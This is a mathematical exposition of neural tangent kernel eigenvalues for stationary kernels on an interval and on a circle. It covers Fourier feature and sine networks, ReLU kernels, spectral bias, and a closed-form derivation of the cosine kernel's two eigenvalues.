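# Eigenvalues of stationary neural tangent kernels on an interval, and which functions wide networks learn quickly

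## From training a wide network to the eigenvalues of a kernel

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) of an input x and many adjustable parameters θ. Gradient descent trains it by starting from random parameters and moving them in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on a set of examples. The course of training is usually hard to predict, because every step also changes how the output depends on the parameters. Under the standard scaling of the parameters, however, a very wide network (one with very many units in each hidden layer) learns almost exactly as regression with a fixed kernel does, which is a much simpler method. A kernel is a function K(x, x') of two inputs, and here it measures how strongly an example at x' influences the prediction at x.

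Each eigenvalue of the kernel sets the speed at which training removes one component of the error. Large eigenvalues usually correspond to slowly varying components. This is the leading explanation of spectral bias, the tendency of networks in experiments to fit low-frequency parts of a target before high-frequency parts. When the inputs lie on a line segment and the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, it is often possible to compute the eigenvalues, or at least how fast they decrease.

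### The tangent kernel and the training equation

Suppose the network should reproduce a target function f*, and that training uses N examples, the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with the target's values at them. The squared loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i;\theta)-f^*(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps: $d\theta/dt=-\nabla_\theta L$. Write $r_t(x)=f(x;\theta_t)-f^*(x)$ for the error at time t. The gradient of the loss is the average of $r_t(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_t)$ over the examples, so the chain rule gives, at any input x,

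$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x;\theta_t)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_t(x,x_i)\,r_t(x_i),\qquad K_t(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t),\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_t)\big\rangle .$$

The function $K_t$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the parameters that move the output at x also move it at x'. The equation is exact for any network, narrow or wide, whose output is differentiable in its parameters, and it also holds for inputs outside the training set.

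The difficulty is that the kernel can change with the training time t. For the straight line f(x) = ax + b, the gradient with respect to (a, b) is (x, 1), so the kernel is xx' + 1 for all values of a and b and stays fixed during training. For f(x) = a·tanh(wx), the gradient depends on a and w, so the kernel changes as they do.

The constant factors in these rates depend on how the loss is written. Dropping the ½ doubles every rate, and summing over examples instead of averaging multiplies every rate by N. Neither choice changes the order in which components are learned.

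### Why the kernel stops moving at large width

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the kernel and proved two facts about it. First, as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, the kernel at random initialization converges to a limit that does not depend on the random draw, only on the network's depth, its activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies) and the variance of the initial parameters. Second, the kernel stays at this limit throughout any fixed span of training time. Their proof takes the widths to infinity one layer after another, for a finite set of examples, and needs an activation function with a bounded second derivative. This excludes the popular ReLU, max(0, x), although they doubted that the condition was necessary and used ReLU in their experiments.

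A network with one hidden layer of m units shows why this happens. Its output is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_jx).$$

Changing a parameter affects the output at a rate of about $1/\sqrt m$, so each parameter moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$ during training. Each move changes the output by about $1/m$, and the $2m$ moves together change it by an amount of order one. The kernel, however, is an average over the $m$ units. If every unit changes by about $1/\sqrt m$, the average changes by no more than that, so the change vanishes as $m \to \infty$.

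Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, extended the result to all training times. They compared a network of width m with its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters around their initial values, and proved that the two outputs never differ by more than order $1/\sqrt m$. The proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel on the training set to be positive and the learning rate to be below a threshold. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers for 131,072 steps on 128 images of handwritten digits, and found that the kernel's drift shrank with width at a rate closer to $1/m$ than to $1/\sqrt m$. The gap between network and linearisation grew with the size of the training set, so a width that suffices for a hundred examples may not suffice for fifty thousand.

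The kernel regime is the setting in which the NTK stays fixed during training. Networks of ordinary width with ordinary training settings often leave it.

### Solving the equation mode by mode

Let the domain be the interval [0,1], and let the examples cover it densely and uniformly. The average over examples then becomes an integral, and the kernel acts through its integral operator, the map that sends a function g to

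$$(Tg)(x)=\int_0^1K(x,x')\,g(x')\,dx' .$$

In the limit of infinite width and unlimited data, the error obeys $dr_t/dt=-T\,r_t$. The eigenfunctions of T split this linear equation into independent equations, one for each eigenfunction, just as eigenvectors do for a system of linear differential equations.

The NTK has the properties this requires. It is symmetric. It is also positive semidefinite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jK(x_i,x_j)\ge 0$ for every choice of points and weights, because that sum is the squared length of the vector $\sum_i c_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$. For a continuous kernel of this kind, Mercer's theorem supplies eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge0$ that tend to zero, with eigenfunctions $\varphi_n$ that are orthogonal and have unit size, such that

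$$T\varphi_n=\lambda_n\varphi_n,\qquad K(x,x')=\sum_{n}\lambda_n\,\varphi_n(x)\,\varphi_n(x').$$

An eigenfunction together with its eigenvalue is a mode. Let $a_n(t)=\int_0^1 r_t(x)\varphi_n(x)\,dx$ be the amount of mode n in the error. Differentiate, then use the symmetry of K to move the operator from $r_t$ onto $\varphi_n$:

$$\frac{da_n}{dt}=-\int_0^1\varphi_n\,(T r_t)\,dx=-\int_0^1(T\varphi_n)\,r_t\,dx=-\lambda_n a_n(t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_n(t)=e^{-\lambda_nt}a_n(0).$$

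The error in mode n shrinks as $\exp(-\lambda_n t)$, independently of the other modes, so mode n takes time of order $1/\lambda_n$ to learn. Reducing the error to one hundredth of its initial value takes $\ln(100)/\lambda_n$, or about $4.6/\lambda_n$. If $\lambda_n = 0$, the error stays constant. The target affects only the starting amounts $a_n(0)$, not the rates.

Jacot and colleagues tried this on 512 images of handwritten digits, for which the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. By the formula, training removes 99% of the first component by time 100, of the second by about 4,300 and of the third by about 5,900. They then chose a target that differed from the untrained network only along the second component, and trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Wider networks followed the predicted exponential more closely. The narrower ones converged faster than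 predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training.

Gradient descent takes steps of finite size η, and each step multiplies the amount of mode n by $1-\eta\lambda_n$. If $\eta\lambda_1$ exceeds 2, the first mode grows instead of shrinking. The step size therefore can't exceed $2/\lambda_1$, so mode n needs at least on the order of $\lambda_1/\lambda_n$ steps. At the largest step size, the number of steps depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues, so multiplying the whole kernel by ten doesn't speed up training.

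The starting error also contains the output of the untrained network, which is a random function. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, remove this output with a method from earlier work. They train the difference of two copies of the network that start with identical parameters, so the initial output is zero and the starting error is the target with its sign reversed.

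Their main result bounds the distance between a real network, with finite width and finitely many random examples, and the ideal law $\exp(-\lambda_nt)$. The network follows the law up to time t within a given tolerance if the number of examples grows like t² and the width like t⁴, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee is tightest for modes with large eigenvalues. For modes with small eigenvalues it needs more examples and a wider network, because those modes take longer to learn. It covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, but again only with smooth activation functions. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and inputs on a sphere. In its theorem, the error along a group of leading modes falls like $(1-\lambda)^s$ after s steps, down to a small floor, where λ is the smallest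 eigenvalue in the group.

The activation function strongly affects how uneven the rates are. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency for ReLU and exponentially for infinitely differentiable activations, which makes high frequencies prohibitively slow to learn in the kernel regime.

### From the kernel matrix to the integral operator

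With N examples, the computable object is the kernel matrix, whose entries are $K(x_i,x_j)$. Take an eigenfunction φ of the integral operator with eigenvalue λ, and list its values at the N points. For points spread uniformly over [0,1],

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}K(x_i,x_j)\,\varphi(x_j)\;\approx\;\int_0^1K(x_i,x')\,\varphi(x')\,dx'=\lambda\,\varphi(x_i).$$

The list of values is therefore nearly an eigenvector of the matrix, with eigenvalue Nλ. The matrix eigenvalues divided by N approach those of the operator as N grows. *On some spectral properties of stochastic similarity matrices for data clustering* (2019) credits Baker with the first formal proof.

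For random points, the absolute error in the sampled operator, compared with the true one, shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, a rate that *Kernel regression in high dimensions* (2020) quotes from earlier work. With 10,000 points the error is of order 0.01, which is small compared with an eigenvalue of 0.3 but much larger than an eigenvalue of 0.00001. A matrix computed from data therefore gives the leading modes reliably, but the tail requires a formula or a finer bound.

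The tail also makes the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest grow without limit as uniformly drawn points fill the domain. *Numerically Stable Sparse Gaussian Processes via Minimum Separation using Cover Trees* (2022) proves this growth for continuous stationary kernels. Fitting every training point exactly therefore takes more and more steps as points are added, though the first few modes take about as long as before.

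### Stationary kernels and the spectral density

A stationary kernel depends only on the difference u = x − x', so we can write it as K(u). Since the kernel is symmetric, K(u) = K(−u). Not every even function can be a tangent kernel, because the matrix of a tangent kernel's values at any finite set of points has no negative eigenvalues. For example, the function that equals 1 for |u| < ½ and 0 beyond gives a matrix with an eigenvalue of 1 − √2, about −0.41, at the points 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

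Bochner's theorem identifies the functions that do qualify. A continuous function K(u) on the real line is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a superposition of waves with non-negative weights:

$$K(u)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}S(\omega)\,e^{i\omega u}\,d\omega,\qquad S(\omega)\ge0,$$

with finite total weight. The function S is the spectral density, the Fourier transform of the kernel, and it gives the weight of each frequency ω. One half of the theorem takes a line:

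$$\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jK(x_i-x_j)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int S(\omega)\,\Big|\sum_jc_je^{i\omega x_j}\Big|^2d\omega\;\ge\;0 .$$

The converse, that every valid kernel arises in this way, is harder to prove. The weight may also be concentrated at isolated frequencies instead of spread out as a density. For example, the kernel cos(bu) has all its weight at b and −b.

### Circle and interval

Join the ends of [0,1] to make a circle, and let K have period 1. Apply the integral operator to the wave $e^{2\pi ijx}$, for a whole number j, and substitute u = x − x':

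$$\int_0^1K(x-x')\,e^{2\pi ijx'}dx'=e^{2\pi ijx}\int_{x-1}^{x}K(u)\,e^{-2\pi iju}\,du .$$

The integrand on the right has period 1, so its integral over any full period does not depend on x. The integral operator therefore multiplies the wave by a constant. This means that on a circle, the modes of every stationary kernel are the Fourier modes, and the eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the kernel. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency have the same eigenvalue because K is even.

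These equal pairs complicate the comparison with a kernel matrix. Random sampling splits each pair slightly, and the two matrix eigenvectors can be any mixture of the sine and the cosine, so only the plane they span converges as the sample grows. Bae and Polonik (2026), in *First-order asymptotic expansions for spectral convergence of compact self-adjoint operators*, treat the eigenvalues in such a cluster together and obtain error estimates that do not get worse when those eigenvalues are close to each other.

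On the interval, with its ends apart, the substitution still works but the last step fails. The multiplier $\int_{x-1}^{x}K(u)e^{-2\pi iju}du$ now varies with x. Its derivative is

$$e^{-2\pi ijx}\,\big(K(x)-K(1-x)\big),$$

which vanishes for all x only if K(x) = K(1 − x), in other words only if the kernel was periodic to begin with. A kernel that decays with distance fails this test. The cause is the edge: a point in the middle of the interval has neighbours on both sides, and a point at 0 has them on one side only. For the kernel exp(−|u|/0.01), a constant function comes back multiplied by 0.02 at the middle of the interval and by 0.01 at either end, so it cannot be an eigenfunction. Far from the edges, measured against the kernel's range, a wave of frequency ω comes back multiplied by roughly S(ω). The spectral density is for this reason a useful first guess at the eigenvalues on an interval,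 though not an exact answer.

Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, state that a stationary NTK with uniformly distributed data has the Fourier basis functions as its eigenfunctions. This is true on the circle and on other domains where a shift always leads to another point of the domain, but not on [0,1]. The kernel cos(b(x − x')) on [0,1] is a counterexample. Wang, Wang and Perdikaris (2020), in *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks*, found eigenfunctions of this kernel that oscillate at frequency b, whether or not a whole number of periods fits into the interval.

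### The eigenvalues have a fixed sum

Set x' = x in Mercer's expansion and integrate over [0,1]. Each $\varphi_n^2$ integrates to one, so

$$\sum_{n}\lambda_n=\int_0^1K(x,x)\,dx=K(0),$$

where the last step uses stationarity: K(x, x) is K(0) at every point. The kernel matrix obeys the same rule exactly, for any N and any placement of the points, since each of its N diagonal entries equals K(0) and the trace divided by N is K(0) again.

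The eigenvalues of a stationary kernel thus have a fixed sum, so spreading it over more modes makes each eigenvalue smaller on average. Suppose K(0) = 1. With two equal modes, each eigenvalue is 0.5, and training cuts the error in those modes to 1% of its initial value by time 9. With a hundred equal modes, each eigenvalue is 0.01, and the same reduction takes until time 460. However, training with the first kernel never reduces the error outside its two modes.

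The sum also limits how fast the network can learn, whichever stationary kernel it has. The first n eigenvalues are each at least $\lambda_n$, so $n\lambda_n\le K(0)$, and the learning time $1/\lambda_n$ of mode n is at least n/K(0). Because the sum is finite, $n\lambda_n$ also tends to zero, so the learning time grows faster than linearly in n.

The choice of kernel can change how the sum of the eigenvalues is divided among the modes. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, call the share that belongs to a group of modes with the same eigenvalue the group's fractional variance. They use it as a rule of thumb for how easily a network learns a target made of those modes. The share has the advantage that rescaling the kernel doesn't change it.

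### The functions that suit a kernel

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel contains the functions g whose mode coefficients $c_n=\int_0^1 g\,\varphi_n\,dx$ make $\sum_n c_n^2/\lambda_n$ finite. The square root of this sum is the RKHS norm of g. Dividing by $\lambda_n$ penalises weight on slow modes, which on a circle amounts to penalising roughness. Differentiating a wave of frequency j p times multiplies its coefficient by a factor proportional to $j^p$. So if the eigenvalues fall like $j^{-2p}$, then $\sum_j c_j^2/\lambda_j$ behaves like $\sum_j j^{2p}c_j^2$, which is, up to a constant, the integral of the squared p-th derivative. The RKHS then consists of the functions whose p-th derivative is square-integrable. If the eigenvalues fall faster than every power of j, all members are infinitely differentiable. A step function has coefficients of size 1/j and belongs to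 none of these spaces, because the sum would converge only for p below ½, and eigenvalues that decay so slowly would not have a finite sum.

A target outside the RKHS can still be learned, but it has more of its weight in the slow modes. The law $\exp(-\lambda_nt)$ holds for any square-integrable target, and Bowman and Montúfar's bounds for finite networks require only that the target be bounded.

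## Which networks have a stationary tangent kernel

Most networks do not have a stationary tangent kernel. Those that do usually have sines and cosines in the first layer. In the simplest case the network draws m frequencies $b_1,\dots,b_m$ at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output weights $a_k$ and $c_k$:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(a_k\cos(b_kx)+c_k\sin(b_kx)\big).$$

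### Fixed random frequencies

The derivative of f with respect to $a_k$ is $\cos(b_kx)/\sqrt m$, and with respect to $c_k$ it is $\sin(b_kx)/\sqrt m$. The NTK sums the products of these derivatives at x and x'. Since cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β),

$$K(x,x')=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\cos\big(b_k(x-x')\big).$$

The model is linear in its trained weights, so its derivatives with respect to those weights do not depend on them. The kernel therefore stays exactly the same throughout training, at any width.

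The kernel has at most 2m nonzero eigenvalues, because the network can only produce weighted sums of its 2m waves. Each eigenfunction is also such a sum. Wang and colleagues state a lemma that every eigenfunction oscillates at the same frequency, the root mean square of the $b_k$. The lemma holds only if all the $b_k$ have the same absolute value. Differentiating the kernel twice multiplies each cosine by $-b_k^2$, so if the absolute values differ, the result is not a constant multiple of the kernel.

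As m grows, the average over frequencies approaches an expected value. If p is the probability density of the frequencies and u = x − x', then

$$K(u)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}p(b)\cos(bu)\,db .$$

By Bochner's theorem, a stationary kernel equals the same integral with S(ω)/2π in place of p, so the density of the random frequencies is the spectral density divided by 2π. If p is not symmetric about zero, its symmetrised version equals S(ω)/2π instead, because the cosine is even. Conversely, any continuous stationary kernel with K(0) = 1 is the kernel of such a network in the wide limit, with frequencies drawn according to its spectral weights. Rahimi and Recht introduced this sampling to approximate stationary kernels, and *Alternating Levenberg-Marquardt Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Fourier-Enhanced Features* (2026) describes how the method relies on Bochner's theorem.

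For Gaussian frequencies b with mean zero and variance σ², differentiating K(u) = E[cos(bu)] gives K'(u) = −E[b sin(bu)], and integration by parts against the Gaussian density turns this into K'(u) = −σ²u·K(u). The solution with K(0) = 1 is exp(−σ²u²/2), a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ and length scale 1/σ. For frequencies uniform between −B and B, averaging cos(bu) gives the sinc kernel, sin(Bu)/(Bu).

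| Distribution of the frequencies | Kernel K(u) |
|---|---|
| One frequency b | cos(bu) |
| Gaussian, variance σ² | exp(−σ²u²/2) |
| Uniform on [−B, B] | sin(Bu)/(Bu) |
| Cauchy, scale γ | exp(−γ\|u\|) |

The Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, so its kernel gives high frequencies far more weight than the Gaussian's does. The uniform distribution gives no weight to frequencies above B.

A real network has finitely many frequencies, so its kernel differs from the limit by a random amount. At distances where the limit has almost vanished, the typical difference is $1/\sqrt{2m}$, or about 0.02 for m = 1,000. Coverage is sparsest at high frequencies. Of 1,000 Gaussian draws, only about three lie more than 3σ from zero, so the network has very few waves to fit detail at that scale. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fourier Feature Pyramids for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, give this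 sparse coverage as a reason for slow convergence when a problem requires high precision. Raising σ adds high frequencies, but because a Gaussian has no upper limit, it also adds some that make training unstable. Zhao, Wang and colleagues instead use a grid of equally spaced frequencies up to a chosen cutoff.

### Training the frequencies as well

Now let every parameter of a one-hidden-layer sine network change in training:

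$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}a_k\sin(b_kx+c_k).$$

At initialization, the output weights $a_k$ have mean zero and variance 1, the frequencies $b_k$ are Gaussian with variance σ², and the phases $c_k$ are uniform on [0, 2π). The NTK is the sum of three terms, one for each kind of parameter.

The output weights contribute the average of sin(bx + c) sin(bx' + c) to the kernel. This product equals ½cos(b(x − x')) − ½cos(b(x + x') + 2c). The second term averages to zero over the random phase c, and the first averages to ½exp(−σ²(x − x')²/2) over b.

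The derivative with respect to a phase is a·cos(bx + c). The average of a² is 1, and the product of the cosines at x and x' averages to the same ½exp(−σ²(x − x')²/2).

The derivative with respect to a frequency is a·x·cos(bx + c). It differs from the phase derivative by the factor x, so this contribution is ½xx' exp(−σ²(x − x')²/2). Adding the three gives

$$K(x,x')=\tfrac12\,(2+xx')\,e^{-\sigma^2(x-x')^2/2}.$$

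The term xx' breaks stationarity. A small change in a frequency shifts the wave by an amount proportional to x, so on [0, 1] it has no effect at x = 0 and its largest effect at x = 1. The diagonal K(x, x) rises from 1 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 1. When the length scale 1/σ is short, the network therefore learns a fine detail near x = 1 up to 1.5 times as fast as the same detail near x = 0.

The variation along the diagonal depends on arbitrary choices. Moving the interval to [−½, ½] reduces it from 50% to 12.5%. Smaller initial output weights also reduce it. If these weights have variance s², the factor in front of the exponential becomes ½(1 + s² + s²xx'), and for s = 0.1 the diagonal on [0,1] varies by only 1%.

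Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, derive a close relative of this kernel. Their model has a trained sine and a trained cosine for each frequency, with no phases. Its kernel is (1 + x·x')exp(−σ²|x − x'|²/2), where the inputs may be vectors. They place the inputs on the unit sphere, or the unit circle in two dimensions. There the x·x' term, which breaks stationarity on an interval, equals 1 − |x − x'|²/2, so the whole kernel depends only on distance. They also compared the formula with the kernels of ten randomly initialised networks of width 1,024 and found close agreement.

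The initial frequencies also matter when a network has to satisfy a differential equation, because the loss then penalises errors in the derivatives of the output, and differentiating a wave of frequency ω multiplies its amplitude by ω. In *Operator-informed initialization for Fourier features physics-informed neural networks*, Molina, Perdikaris and colleagues (2026) find that the speed at which such a network learns a frequency depends mainly on the product of the spectral density of the initial weights and a factor from the equation. For an equation in the second derivative, this factor is ω⁴, so initial frequencies with density proportional to ω⁻⁴ over some band would roughly equalise the speeds within it. Molina and colleagues choose the initial weights to counter the equation's factor in this way. Their derivation leaves out the terms from the domain's boundary, and they only conjecture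 that the remaining term is one of the main drivers of learning speed.

### Sinusoidal networks

Networks with sine activations are often used to fit images, audio and solutions of differential equations. The best-known design is SIREN (sinusoidal representation network), which Sitzmann and colleagues introduced in 2020. De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter (2022) analysed SIREN and a simplified version of it in *Simple Initialization and Parametrization of Sinusoidal Networks via Their Kernel Bandwidth*.

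The first layer of the simplified network computes sin(ω(wx + v)), where w and v start as standard Gaussian variables and ω is a fixed number. The frequency is ωw, so ω plays the part of σ. However, the trained parameter is w, and a small change in w moves the frequency ω times as far. This multiplies the kernel contributions of the first layer by ω². With one hidden layer and a trained output bias, the kernel is

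$$K(x,x')=\tfrac12\big(1+\omega^2(1+xx')\big)e^{-\omega^2(x-x')^2/2}+\tfrac12\big(\omega^2(1+xx')-1\big)e^{-2\omega^2-\omega^2(x+x')^2/2}+1 .$$

The middle term appears because the phases are Gaussian rather than uniform. It is negligible for practical values of ω, since $e^{-2\omega^2}$ is already 0.0003 at ω = 2. For large ω, the remaining terms sum to approximately ½ω²(1 + xx')exp(−ω²(x − x')²/2).

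The formula printed in the paper mistakenly adds ω²(1 + xx') and has the wrong sign in front of the middle term. The paper's expression for the average product of two cosines includes an extra 1, which would make the average of cos² larger than 1. De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter report a peak height of about ω²/2 at x = x' = 0, which agrees with the corrected formula. The extra term would make the peak three times as high.

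They conclude that the kernel is close to a Gaussian whose bandwidth ω the user can set. When ω is large, the kernel is nearly Gaussian around any given point, because the exponential decays before 1 + xx' has changed much. But the height still varies. On their domain [−1, 1], the peak is about twice as high at either end as in the middle, and increasing ω does not change that ratio. Their graphs don't show this because they compare the kernel with a Gaussian along the line x' = 0, where xx' vanishes.

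SIREN draws its first-layer weights uniformly from [−c, c], so the same calculation gives a sinc instead of an exponential, and the kernel for large ω is proportional to (1 + xx')·sin(cωu)/(cωu). The spectral density drops abruptly to zero at the frequency cω. With one-dimensional input, the original SIREN recipe draws frequencies between −30 and 30, or at most about five full waves per unit of length.

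### What happens with depth

In a deeper network, each additional layer multiplies the NTK of the layers below by a factor and adds a term. If the first layer has uniform random phases, these factors and terms depend only on x − x'. Multiplying by these factors doesn't remove the xx' from the first layer, so it remains at any depth. Freezing the first-layer frequencies removes it and makes the kernel of a sine network of any depth exactly stationary in the wide limit.

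De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter computed the kernels of deeper networks and found that they still look like Gaussians with a width set mainly by ω. For SIREN, each later layer multiplies the sinc by something close to a Gaussian, which damps its oscillations, so the kernel approaches a Gaussian as layers are added. In their setting, the peak height roughly halves with each layer.

Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik (2025), in *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network*, found that the original SIREN recipe has the opposite effect: the average eigenvalue grows exponentially with depth. The two results are consistent, because they concern different initial weights. At infinite width, each sine layer multiplies the squared size of the gradients by

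$$g=\frac{c_w^2}{6}\big(1+e^{-2s^2}\big),$$

where $c_w$ sets the range of the layer's weights and s² is the variance of the values that enter the sine. The weights and biases in de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter's analysis have variance 1, which makes g about 0.53. The original SIREN weights make g about 1.2, so ten additional layers multiply the average eigenvalue by about six. With the default weights of PyTorch, a widely used software library, g is about one third, and the eigenvalues settle at a low level.

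For weights with g = 1, the theory predicts that the average eigenvalue grows in proportion to depth. Combette and colleagues recommend one of the many such choices, in which s² shrinks towards zero with depth, so that sin z is nearly z in the deep layers. For this choice, the measured eigenvalues grew more slowly than predicted and seemed to level off, which they attribute to the slow convergence of s² in networks of finite depth.

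Depth changes the ratios between the eigenvalues as well as their size, because a sine applied to a mixture of waves creates new waves at the sums and differences of their frequencies. This spreads the kernel's weight to frequencies that the first layer never contained. Combette and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix at 512 points and compared them with Fourier modes. With the recommended weights, low frequencies kept the largest eigenvalues at every depth, and the eigenvectors matched Fourier modes almost perfectly below the first layer's cutoff. With the original SIREN weights, the largest eigenvalues increasingly belonged to higher frequencies as depth grew. The rule that the distribution of first-layer frequencies equals the spectral density is therefore reliable for one hidden layer, but not for a deep sine network with arbitrary weights.

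### ReLU networks on an interval and on a circle

A plain ReLU network has no waves in it, and its kernel on an interval is not stationary. One hidden layer is enough to show this. Let the weights and biases of the hidden layer be standard Gaussian variables, and write the input together with the bias as the vector z = (x, 1). If θ is the angle between z and z', then

$$K(x,x')=\frac{|z||z'|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

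Here $|z|=\sqrt{1+x^2}$, so the diagonal K(x, x) = 1 + x² doubles from x = 0 to x = 1. Pairs of points the same distance apart also have different values, with K(0, 0.5) at 0.93 and K(0.5, 1) at 1.43. *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the kernel of a four-layer ReLU network is not shift-invariant either and has no clear peak at x = x', which makes it a poor kernel for regression in one dimension.

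If the network has no biases and its input is the point (cos 2πx, sin 2πx) on the unit circle, the same formula applies with |z| = |z'| = 1. The angle θ is 2π times the distance between x and x' measured around the circle. The kernel depends only on this distance, so it is stationary.

Random Gaussian weights have no preferred direction, so rotating both inputs together leaves the wide-limit kernel of a fully connected network unchanged. The kernel therefore depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. If all inputs have the same length, it is a function h of their dot product, whatever the depth and activation function.

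### Fourier features in front of an ordinary network

Tancik and colleagues use this fact to give any fully connected network a stationary kernel. They replace the input x by a list of Fourier features with fixed frequencies $b_j$ and amplitudes $\alpha_j$:

$$\gamma(x)=\big(\alpha_1\cos2\pi b_1x,\ \alpha_1\sin2\pi b_1x,\ \dots,\ \alpha_m\cos2\pi b_mx,\ \alpha_m\sin2\pi b_mx\big).$$

The squared length of γ(x) is $\sum_j\alpha_j^2$ at every x, so all inputs to the network lie on one sphere. Their dot product is a sum of cosines of the difference. The NTK of the whole network is therefore

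$$K(x,x')=h\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j^2\cos\big(2\pi b_j(x-x')\big)\Big),$$

which depends only on x − x'. The argument needs the frequencies to stay fixed. If they are trained, the gradients with respect to them bring factors of x and x' back in.

The sum inside h is the kernel of a linear model on the same features, and $\alpha_j^2$ is the weight of frequency $b_j$. A user can emphasise a frequency by giving it a larger amplitude or by drawing more frequencies near it. The function h adds new frequencies. For example, the square of cos(2πbu) is ½ + ½cos(4πbu), so a single feature frequency b produces weight at 2b, and higher powers produce weight at further multiples. Zhao and colleagues describe the resulting spectrum as spreading around each feature frequency and falling off smoothly.

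This spreading can be large. Li and Pathak computed the eigenvalues for inputs on a circle. In their model with one hidden layer, high frequencies had sizeable eigenvalues only when σ was around 100 to 1,000. With an infinitely wide ReLU network of three hidden layers on top of the features, σ between 1 and 10 was enough.

If the frequencies $b_j$ are whole numbers, the composed kernel has period 1 and its modes are exactly the Fourier modes. Tancik and colleagues use whole-number frequencies with amplitudes $1/j^p$ in their one-dimensional experiments and compute all the eigenvalues from the Fourier transform of one row of the kernel matrix. However, the features are then identical at x = 0 and x = 1, so the network must give the same output at both ends. Random Gaussian frequencies do not impose this condition, but their kernel is not periodic, so its modes are only approximately Fourier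 modes.

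## The cosine kernel: two eigenvalues in closed form

The smallest network with fixed random frequencies has a single frequency b and the kernel cos(b(x − x')). On [0,1] this kernel has exactly two nonzero eigenvalues, (1 + sin(b)/b)/2 and (1 − sin(b)/b)/2. Wang and colleagues state this result as a proposition. The derivation uses only the cosine addition formula and a 2 by 2 matrix.

### From the integral operator to a matrix

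The addition formula splits the kernel into two products, each with one factor in x and one in x':

$$\cos\big(b(x-x')\big)=\cos(bx)\cos(bx')+\sin(bx)\sin(bx').$$

Applied to a function g, the integral operator therefore gives

$$(Tg)(x)=\cos(bx)\int_0^1\cos(bx')\,g(x')\,dx'+\sin(bx)\int_0^1\sin(bx')\,g(x')\,dx'.$$

The two integrals are just numbers, so Tg is a weighted sum of cos(bx) and sin(bx) whatever g is. An eigenfunction with λ ≠ 0 equals Tg/λ, so it must have the form $g(x)=C_1\cos(bx)+C_2\sin(bx)$. Inserting this form and comparing the coefficients of the two waves on each side turns the integral equation into

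$$\begin{pmatrix}I_1&I_2\\I_2&I_3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}C_1\\C_2\end{pmatrix}=\lambda\begin{pmatrix}C_1\\C_2\end{pmatrix},$$

with

$$I_1=\int_0^1\cos^2(bx)\,dx=\tfrac12+\tfrac{\sin2b}{4b},\quad I_2=\int_0^1\cos(bx)\sin(bx)\,dx=\tfrac{1-\cos2b}{4b},\quad I_3=\int_0^1\sin^2(bx)\,dx=\tfrac12-\tfrac{\sin2b}{4b}.$$

The diagonal entries add up to 1. The determinant is

$$I_1I_3-I_2^2=\frac14-\frac{\sin^2(2b)+(1-\cos2b)^2}{16b^2}=\frac14-\frac{2-2\cos2b}{16b^2}=\frac14-\frac{\sin^2b}{4b^2}.$$

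The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2-\lambda+\frac14-\frac{\sin^2b}{4b^2}=0$, so

$$\lambda=\frac12\Big(1\pm\frac{\sin b}{b}\Big).$$

They add up to 1, as they must for a stationary kernel with K(0) = 1.

### The same calculation about the midpoint

Measuring position from the middle of the interval makes the matrix diagonal. Let y = x − ½, which runs from −½ to ½. The kernel depends only on differences, so it is still cos(b(y − y')). The product cos(by)·sin(by) is odd in y and integrates to zero, so cos(by) and sin(by) are themselves the eigenfunctions. Their eigenvalues are

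$$\lambda_{\cos}=\int_{-1/2}^{1/2}\cos^2(by)\,dy=\frac12\Big(1+\frac{\sin b}{b}\Big),\qquad\lambda_{\sin}=\int_{-1/2}^{1/2}\sin^2(by)\,dy=\frac12\Big(1-\frac{\sin b}{b}\Big).$$

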